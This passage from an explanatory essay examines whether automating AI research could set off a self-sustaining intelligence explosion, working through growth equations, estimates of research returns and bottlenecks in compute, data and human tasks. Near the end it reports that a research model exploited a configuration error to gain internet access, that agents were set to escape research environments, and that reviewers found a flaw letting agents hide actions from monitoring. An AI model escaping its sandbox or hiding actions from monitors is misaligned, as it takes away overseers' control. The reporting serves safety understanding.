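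This pools knowledge through text, which is closer to how people share it than to Hinton's exchange of weights. The weights usually stay the same until the developer trains a new version. Evidence that models get better at a job through practice is also still limited. Epoch AI found little sign of it in a board game test in July. Trammell discussed continual learning the same month and treated its benefits for AI teams as something investment should eventually bring.

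### A million mediocre researchers

OpenAI might be able to run enough copies of a model to do the work of 20 million average researchers. That workforce may still be unable to do everything a brilliant researcher could, although people easily assume otherwise. Chan and colleagues warn that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Forethought expects the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

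Whether more copies can make up for a lack of ability depends on why the copies fail. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of finding an important idea, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of finding it. If the idea depends on a way of thinking that the model lacks, even 20 million copies won't find it. A developer can begin to tell these cases apart by running the model many times on a problem whose solution it hasn't seen, and checking whether the number of successes keeps rising with the number of attempts.

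Someone also has to recognise the right answer. In the Colombian law test, the correct answer was nearly always among the 15 models' responses, but the vote often failed to select it. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, so one success is enough even if a thousand other attempts fail. A laboratory choosing next year's research direction has no such check. If 20 million copies each propose a direction, the laboratory will need good judgement to choose among them, which another million copies won't provide.

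## Calculating whether the feedback loop sustains itself

If a laboratory put millions of competent artificial researchers to work, AI research would speed up. For an intelligence explosion to occur, the better AI systems this research produces would have to speed it up again, even though the easiest discoveries had already been made. Economists have studied other industries where research effort grows while the problems get harder, and their equations give a fairly simple condition for effort to outpace difficulty.

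### Four loops from AI to better AI

AI can contribute to better AI in at least four ways:

- Software: AI systems find better algorithms and training methods. The same chips can then train a more capable model or run more copies, which do more research.
- Chip design: AI systems design better chips, so the same money buys more computing power.
- Chip production: AI systems, eventually with robots, build and run more chip factories.
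- Revenue: AI products earn money, and their developers spend it on more chips and data.

The software loop is the fastest because it needs no new equipment, whereas a new chip design must be tested and manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build.

The revenue loop is also slower than the software loop, because a company has to order chips and build data centres before its income becomes computing power. But it doesn't require AI to do any research, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the revenue loop is already running.

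The fastest feedback loop may not be the one most likely to sustain itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but the order makes sense because a factory, unlike a discovery, is useful to duplicate.

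### Loops in combination

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to compare loops. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak. Suppose that algorithms that are 1% better make models 0.5% more capable, and that models that are 1% more capable speed up research on algorithms by 1.2%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6.

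The strengths of separate feedback loops add up. In one model, progress accelerates if the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1, after adjusting for how much harder new ideas have become to find. If software contributed 0.7, and extra compute and data contributed 0.4, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their total would be 1.1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole economy. In the paper's model, AI does some share of the tasks in each sector, including research. Higher output pays for more chips, so the supply of AI labour grows with the economy, unlike the supply of human workers. Research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effects outweigh diminishing returns.

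Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating just 13% of tasks in each sector would be enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. In their model, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much more slowly. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research combined with 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

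The economy might not explode once AI can help with 13% of office work. The 13% figure assumes that more output from automated tasks can always make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. If it can't, additional AI workers become less and less useful and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, though they also show that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. And if the feedback loops were only slightly stronger than the threshold, output might take many decades to reach the explosive phase.

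The result shows that a weak software loop wouldn't rule out an explosion, because the slower loops might add enough feedback to sustain one. But if the software loop is strong enough alone, an explosion could start before anyone builds a new factory. Most of the calculations therefore focus on software and hold the stock of chips constant.

### Jones's growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. (He isn't the Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge.) In the notation that Chan and colleagues use, it is:

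dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. *E* is the effective workforce, and λ is the discount for working in parallel. The new quantity, β, measures how fast ideas become harder to find as the field advances.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

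growth rate = E^λ × A^(−β)

If the workforce stays the same and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. With β at 1, every doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. With β at 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as long. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that AI research has already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

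Full automation changes the calculation because the workforce now depends on *A*. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. So *E* equals *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

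We can also think of r as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research doubles efficiency twice, which makes the workforce four times as large. That is more than enough for the next doubling of research. If r is 0.5, doubling the research makes the workforce only 1.4 times as large, so the next doubling takes longer.

This gives a precise version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If every generation took equally long to build, an r of exactly 1 would mean steady gains of, say, 10% per generation. With r below 1, the gains would shrink, as in Chalmers's example of a series that levels off. In Jones's equation, however, they shrink more slowly and *A* never stops growing.

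### How the doublings speed up

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which gives r of about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before (1 ÷ 1.31). If the first doubling took 100 days, the next three would take 76, 58 and 44 days.

Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is questionable, since most economists take λ to be at most 1, as Tadepalli does. Historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either number separately, so if λ is lower than 1.40, β is probably lower too. Lowering only λ, to 1, would make r 0.99 and eliminate the acceleration. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β is about 0.72, and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last.

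The same formula gives the ratio for other values:

| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% |
| 1.39 | 1 | 82% |
| 1.39 | 0.3 | 94% |
| 1 | any value | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 105% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 119% |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how sharply. With r at 1.39 and λ at 0.3, an explosion would begin so gradually that it might be hard to notice for several doublings.

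Taken literally, the equation implies infinite progress in finite time if r stays above 1. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 4.2 times the length of the first. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs a model uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

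### Estimates from other industries and from software

Nobody has fully automated a field of research, so researchers have to estimate r from fields where people did the work. When research effort and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, r equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Between 1971 and 2014, the density of computer chips doubled roughly 21 times, or about once every two years, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Chip research therefore had an r of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, their estimates imply an r of only about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases.

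We can't apply either number directly to the software loop. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. An estimate for labour alone, with equipment held constant, would be lower.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied software, including the chess program Stockfish. Its developers have improved it since 2013, so that it needs less and less computing power to play equally well. The researchers estimated r for Stockfish at about 0.825. At that value, progress in computer chess would slow down even if chess programs could do their developers' work. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, so a smooth equation fits its history poorly. Erdil and colleagues also warn that sparse data and uncertain measures can make such estimates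 unreliable in general.

Estimates for AI itself are mostly higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. To estimate how fast and large an explosion would be, Forethought used a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. All three central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but two of the intervals extend well below 1, where progress would fade.

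Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of AI laboratories. By their figures, labour grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency grew about threefold. That makes r about 0.95 for all inputs together. If the computing power for research couldn't grow, r would be about a third as high.

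A different estimate of efficiency growth would change the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues list several, some for the whole process of making a model and some only for pretraining, the main stage of training on huge amounts of text. Dividing each one by the same 3.2-fold growth in inputs (using logarithms, because growth compounds) gives:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | What it covers | r |
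|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of frontier models | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 0.95 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | The whole process, by a 2026 estimate | 2.0 |

These rows mix different periods and definitions, so none is a reliable estimate of r. But they show that reasonable choices of data can easily put the estimate above or below 1.

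### Why the estimates may be wrong

Researchers rarely have good data on how much work went into a field, so Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in it. This leaves out unpublished work inside companies and counts a brilliant researcher the same as an average one. The estimate of r also depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Suppose efficiency doubles in a year. If the number of authors in a narrow field triples that year, r is 0.63. If the number in a broader field grows by only half, r is 1.71. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is young, because they start from a smaller base.

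The input data may have a deeper problem. A sensible measure of research effort should predict progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues find that often none of the available measures does so to a statistically significant degree. Effort obviously matters, but the data may be too limited for researchers to estimate how much.

Computing power also grew quickly while researchers were improving the software, so some apparent software progress may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little, so it would have helped much less if chips had been scarce. Chan and colleagues explain that this biases estimates of r upward, because the software loop has to work without growth in computing power.

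Other omissions bias the estimates downward. Most estimates cover pretraining but leave out later improvements, such as additional training on difficult problems or better tools for using a model. Counting these might show that the same effort produces faster progress. Estimates may also be too low if a more capable researcher is worth more than any number of weaker ones.

Most estimates of r for AI research also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The equation requires inference efficiency, the computing power needed to run a model at that level, because this determines how many more copies can run on the same chips. Better training makes a laboratory's AI researchers more capable but does not increase their number. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to capability,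 but they concede that this may be wrong.

The estimates aren't fully independent. Chan and colleagues take their λ and β from Ho and Whitfill, and Davidson is an author of their paper and of the Forethought and NBER papers. Estimates of r above 1 in several papers may therefore rest partly on the same evidence.

### Separating more researchers from better ones

Tadepalli does not treat more copies and better copies as interchangeable. The standard equation implies that enough mediocre researchers could always replace a brilliant one. He finds this implausible, so in his model an explosion requires two conditions to hold.

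The efficiency condition, which is nearly the same as r above 1, requires research to increase the supply of AI labour fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. The capability condition requires research to reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do fast enough to keep those tasks from limiting overall progress. With Tadepalli's value for how well tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would increase research output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of the tasks at most about 370-fold.

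Gains in efficiency and gains in capability can't replace each other. If models needed less computing power to run but became no more capable, enormous numbers of copies would end up waiting for people. The developer would have to spread the same limited computing power over more tasks if models became more capable but still needed as much of it to run.

Tadepalli estimates capability growth using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Converting it into a share of research tasks requires an assumption about how many tasks are very long. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling brings the same fraction of the remaining long tasks within reach. If that fraction were a fifth, about 41% of the tasks that only humans could do would remain after four doublings.

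The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns is much lower, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both have to be above 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. It had the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, which fairly reflects how little we can conclude from the historical data. The figure isn't quite a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments and assumes that recent rates of progress are a guide to a period in which AI does much more of the work. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, whereas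 knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

AI companies could supply much of the missing data. They know how much computing power they used to train each model and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. A company could also give similar research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose this kind of experiment because it could separate the effect of research from the effect of more computing power.

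### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the usual case for an explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. His target is the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Sustained, accelerating growth on this scale would be extraordinary, so the claim requires very strong evidence.
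2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A process with many steps can go only as fast as its slowest essential step.
4. Physical resources are limited.
5. Large increases in computing power often bring much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear growth in players' ratings.

He also argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't give enough evidence to overcome these doubts.

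The growth equation already accounts for Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find, through β. Chip research is one of the best-known examples of this, yet its r was about 5. If denser chips had automatically produced a proportionate number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the harder problems. So Thorstad has to show that returns diminish faster than the automated workforce grows, not just that they diminish. The US economy, with an r of about 0.3, is an example in his favor.

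His argument about performance is harder to answer, partly because it depends on the scale. When chess ratings rise by equal steps, each player beats the previous one equally convincingly, and nobody knows whether research ability resembles the rating or the computing power behind it. Chalmers faced the same difficulty in deciding what "proportionate" means. Someone who expects an explosion can reply that the loop works by adding researchers, so it doesn't require each copy to become more intelligent. But in Tadepalli's model, more copies help less and less if they can't take over the tasks that people still do, which suggests that this reply is incomplete. His estimates of capability growth favor an explosion, but he extrapolates them from software and research tasks that METR could measure.

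Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence. An r of 1.07, with an interval that extends down to 0.45, wouldn't justify confidence either that an explosion will happen or that it won't. But the conclusion he attacks is stronger than the broader meaning of "intelligence explosion". AI research could make several years of progress in a few months without producing a system orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

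His points about slow steps and limited resources can't be settled with this equation, because it leaves most of them out.

### Full automation is not enough

An explosion need not follow once AI systems can do all AI research. The usual error is to assume that it must, which Cunningham and colleagues trace to Good's "unquestionably". People easily make this mistake because full automation would greatly increase the workforce, and they imagine that increase repeating itself. A good way to catch the error is to ask whether an argument would change if r were 0.5, because an argument that wouldn't change has left out diminishing returns.

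Full automation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for humans, but an explosion can still happen if the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough. Finding one task that AI can't do therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

Progress could be dramatic even if r is below 1. Suppose full automation suddenly makes research 16 times faster, as a 10,000-fold larger workforce would with λ at 0.3. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. Progress slows from the first day, but it starts so fast that efficiency doubles 13 times in little more than the time one doubling used to take. If r is 0.3, each doubling takes about 62% longer than the last, and research falls back to its old speed after fewer than six doublings.

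Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion, even in the broader sense. The example with r at 0.8 suggests that such an explosion may be possible without it if automation arrives suddenly and the workforce is large enough. Both conditions are uncertain. Automation would probably arrive gradually, which would spread the jump over a longer period. Trammell's argument for Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt that research could absorb 10,000 times as many researchers at once.

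## Checking for bottlenecks

The growth equation includes researchers and ideas but leaves out chips for experiments, training data and building permits. If AI research needs something that automated researchers can't supply, the feedback loop could stall even with r above 1.

An input is a bottleneck if the other inputs can't replace it. Suppose a research project takes five days of thinking, followed by five days of experiments. AI makes the thinking 100 times faster but doesn't change the experiments. The project now takes 5.05 days, about half as long as before. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would be only 72 minutes shorter.

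How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work is taken up by steps it can't speed up. If thinking takes nine days of a ten-day project, and AI does the thinking 100 times faster but can't shorten the other day, the whole project goes about nine times faster. Some people miss this when they see AI write code 100 times faster and expect research to speed up as much, as do others who find one step that AI can't speed up and conclude that it can't accelerate research much.

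Cunningham and colleagues apply this arithmetic to the computing power that a model needs. If two necessary processes each use some of it and AI can improve only one, efficiency rises quickly until that process uses almost no computing power, then stops rising. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

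### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory had 100 times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have 1% as much computing power. They might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, or spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer that question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the computing power used.

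Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly companies responded, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers are added.

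The table uses their formula to calculate what happens when a laboratory adds researchers but no computing power, assuming that both inputs matter equally at the start:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | No ceiling |
| 1 | 10-fold | No ceiling |
| 0.89 | 7-fold | Roughly 300-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
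| 0 | No increase | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would easily allow an intelligence explosion. Their second was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ because they measure computing differently over the same history. The first uses raw computing power. Companies bought far more of it per employee as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace people. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. If people could easily replace experiments, companies should have shifted towards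 hiring people, but in the data they didn't. So the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio may also be wrong for OpenAI itself. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

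The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, although this one moved the estimate below 1. The difference between 0.89 and 1 may not matter much in practice, since a 300-fold ceiling is so high that something else would probably stop the explosion first.

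One reply to the worry about experiments is that researchers can learn from small ones. If a run with a thousandth of the computing power predicts what will work at full size, a laboratory can do 1,000 times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu accept this, but point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues think such continued improvement is plausible, because automated researchers could work on the prediction methods themselves.

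They also suggest that better software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, that research could shift towards approaches that use less computing power, and that some algorithms could be improved without experiments. But more efficient experiments don't help if they have to be run at frontier scale. An algorithm that doubles efficiency does so for both the experiments and the final training run, so the laboratory can still run only as many frontier-size experiments as before.

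Cunningham and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power for experiments is a bottleneck by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add 5% and doubling the computing power would add 60%, computing power is the bottleneck. The randomised trial that Ho and Whitfill propose would be more reliable, and a company could run it more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people.

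### Computing power for training

Even a laboratory with enough compute for experiments might find that its new ideas work only in training runs larger than it can carry out. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In their main model, they assumed that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, because any difference appeared minor in their data.

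Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the standard design before transformers. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

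They then compared LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was about eight times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a more demanding one. When they extrapolated this widening gap to the computing power used in 2023, switching to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. Correcting the balance between model size and training data improved it another 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold, but the switch to transformers and the corrected balance accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

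This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out newer methods such as reinforcement learning on difficult problems. But the main finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, doesn't depend on the exact total.

If that is right, estimates of r could be much too high for a software loop with fixed computing power. The estimate for AI laboratories is about 0.95, because efficiency tripled each year while research inputs grew 3.2-fold. But if a factor of 1.5 in that efficiency gain came from larger training runs getting more out of existing ideas, new research only doubled efficiency, and r falls to about 0.60.

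Gundlach and colleagues give a more extreme example, a hypothetical series of models that use the same methods with more and more computing power. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary modern transformer. A graph might therefore appear to show rapid algorithmic progress even when the models use no new ideas.

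Good ideas can also be hard to recognise because a method that would be excellent in a huge training run may look mediocre in a small one. For example, an influential formula from 2020 set the amount of training data for large models too low, partly because researchers had derived it from models that were too small. However, Gundlach and colleagues compared very small models of several sizes and saw the transformer's advantage grow with size. Automated researchers could do the same with new designs, although Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won.

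Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but question whether it will hold in the future. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of what they had, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how well that search would go, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

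A fair test would measure efficiency every year at several fixed amounts of compute. If researchers kept finding large improvements at a fixed amount, a shortage of training compute wouldn't stop the loop. If new methods helped only in training runs larger than any before, training compute would be the bottleneck.

### Data and feedback from the world

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but this becomes less useful once a model is better than the experts.

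Some people conclude that AI can't go far beyond human knowledge by training on human data. To discover something that nobody could teach it, a system has to try strategies that aren't in its training data and get feedback from reality about which ones work. AlphaGo Zero could do both, because it could try any legal move and the rules of Go determined who had won.

This argument is right that new knowledge eventually has to come from new observations, but it doesn't imply that progress stops at the human level. Existing data contain patterns that nobody has noticed, as Swanson's fish oil case showed, and a better reasoner may get more out of the same evidence. Simulations based on known physics and chemistry can also answer questions that nobody has asked. A model could therefore go some way beyond human knowledge before it needed new observations.

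In mathematics and programming, companies have already found a way round the shortage of human examples. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, was a prominent early success of this method. Similar automatic checks can guide AI research. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes and tests algorithms. It found improvements that cut the training time of language models by a small amount, 1%, without needing a person to show it the answer.

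Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of text and better material for the later stages of training. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, so a data shortage needn't hold them back. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text was probably a one-time gain, but that companies can keep producing new practice problems, which AI systems can help design.

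Fields provide feedback at very different speeds. An AI agent can change a training program, run it for an hour and see whether the result improved. At that rate, one machine could test 8,760 changes a year. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks may have to follow thousands of patients for years, and greater intelligence would not make those patients age faster. Choosing experiments better would help, and so would simulation, to the extent that it resembled a human body.

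A shortage of data might hold back AI in biology but have little effect on AI research or mathematics. An intelligence explosion could then produce systems that are extraordinary at designing algorithms but only moderately better at medicine. AI research isn't completely immune, though, because an hour-long test can't show whether a model has good judgement about a two-year project.

If models given more computing power kept improving at problems with checkable answers but stopped improving in fields where results come slowly, the likely bottleneck would be data. If practice on short, checkable research problems also stopped improving performance on long, open-ended ones, the supply of useful feedback would be limiting AI research too, and therefore the feedback loop.

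### Tasks that resist automation

AI researchers often say that models lack "taste", the judgement that tells a good scientist which problems are worth working on. The evidence for this has weakened. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic tested Claude against human researchers on decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones.

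Other results are less favourable. Another study they cite found that AI systems attempting research had weaknesses in taste and execution. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR found that an agent in the contest to train a small language model quickly made cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than the returns to human work did. That result comes from a single run, but it suggests agents can exhaust the easy ideas and then gain little from further spending.

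Judgement, then, is probably not permanently beyond AI. But winning 64% of individual decisions in a company's own test is quite different from choosing a good research programme, where one early mistake can waste a year.

Growth economists have a general reason to worry about the tasks AI can't do. Benjamin Jones has argued that bottlenecks reduce the value of extra AI in research when human labour doesn't grow with it. In earlier work with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, he compared this to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers have become enormously better at arithmetic, but the economy hasn't grown in proportion because arithmetic is now a tiny part of what limits it.

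If people still have to do 10% of the work in AI research, and AI does the rest instantly, research can become at most ten times faster. For it to become 100 times faster, people's share would have to fall to 1%. A few remaining tasks can therefore limit the speed of the whole process. Davidson and colleagues found that a feedback loop could still accelerate if AI took over those tasks quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks AI will take over last or how long that will take.

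If the tasks AI can't do were a bottleneck, AI would do a rising share of the work without making whole projects any faster. Finished code and results would pile up until someone made a decision. Companies would also bid up the pay of the few people who could do the remaining tasks, since each of them would be delaying an enormous amount of cheap AI labour.

### Local opposition and deliberate pauses

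A company with the money and technology for more computing power may still lack permission to build it. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 US data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). In the second quarter, the total was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

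Estimates of halted data center investment in the third quarter differ by a factor of two. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion. According to *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the data firm Heatmap Pro counted about $130 billion in cancellations that quarter and at least $260 billion for the year through September. Heatmap considers its figure an underestimate because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

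A planned data centre may represent many years of spending, and a developer that loses in one town can try another, so dividing the $260 billion by the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year would not show how much of the expansion opposition has stopped. But moving is getting harder. More than 300 local governments have imposed bans or moratoriums, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and in July New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count that a campaign group cites in FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*.

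Local opposition mainly limits new computing power, so it wouldn't directly stop an explosion driven by software on existing chips. It would do so indirectly if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most large software gains depend on growing training runs. The clearest sign of a political bottleneck would be slower growth in total AI computing power while companies were still willing to pay for more. Canceled projects alone don't show such a bottleneck. Total AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

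A developer can also stop the loop on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed that day. The pause had therefore interrupted both the production of better models and the research that its existing models were doing.

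OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming training. On 22 October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

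An 11-day pause at one company is too short to count as a bottleneck. Pauses would become one if they lasted for months, or if every leading developer had to stop until it met the same safety conditions. A pause of any given length would also set a company back further as research accelerated. If AI research were running at twelve times its present pace, a company that paused for 11 days would lose more than four months of progress at today's speed, and competitors that didn't pause could gain that much on it.

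## Estimating how fast and how far an explosion could run

If the feedback loop sustains itself and no bottleneck stops it, its speed and endpoint would depend mainly on how long the first doubling of software efficiency takes, how much shorter each later doubling is, and how many doublings are possible before software reaches a limit.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

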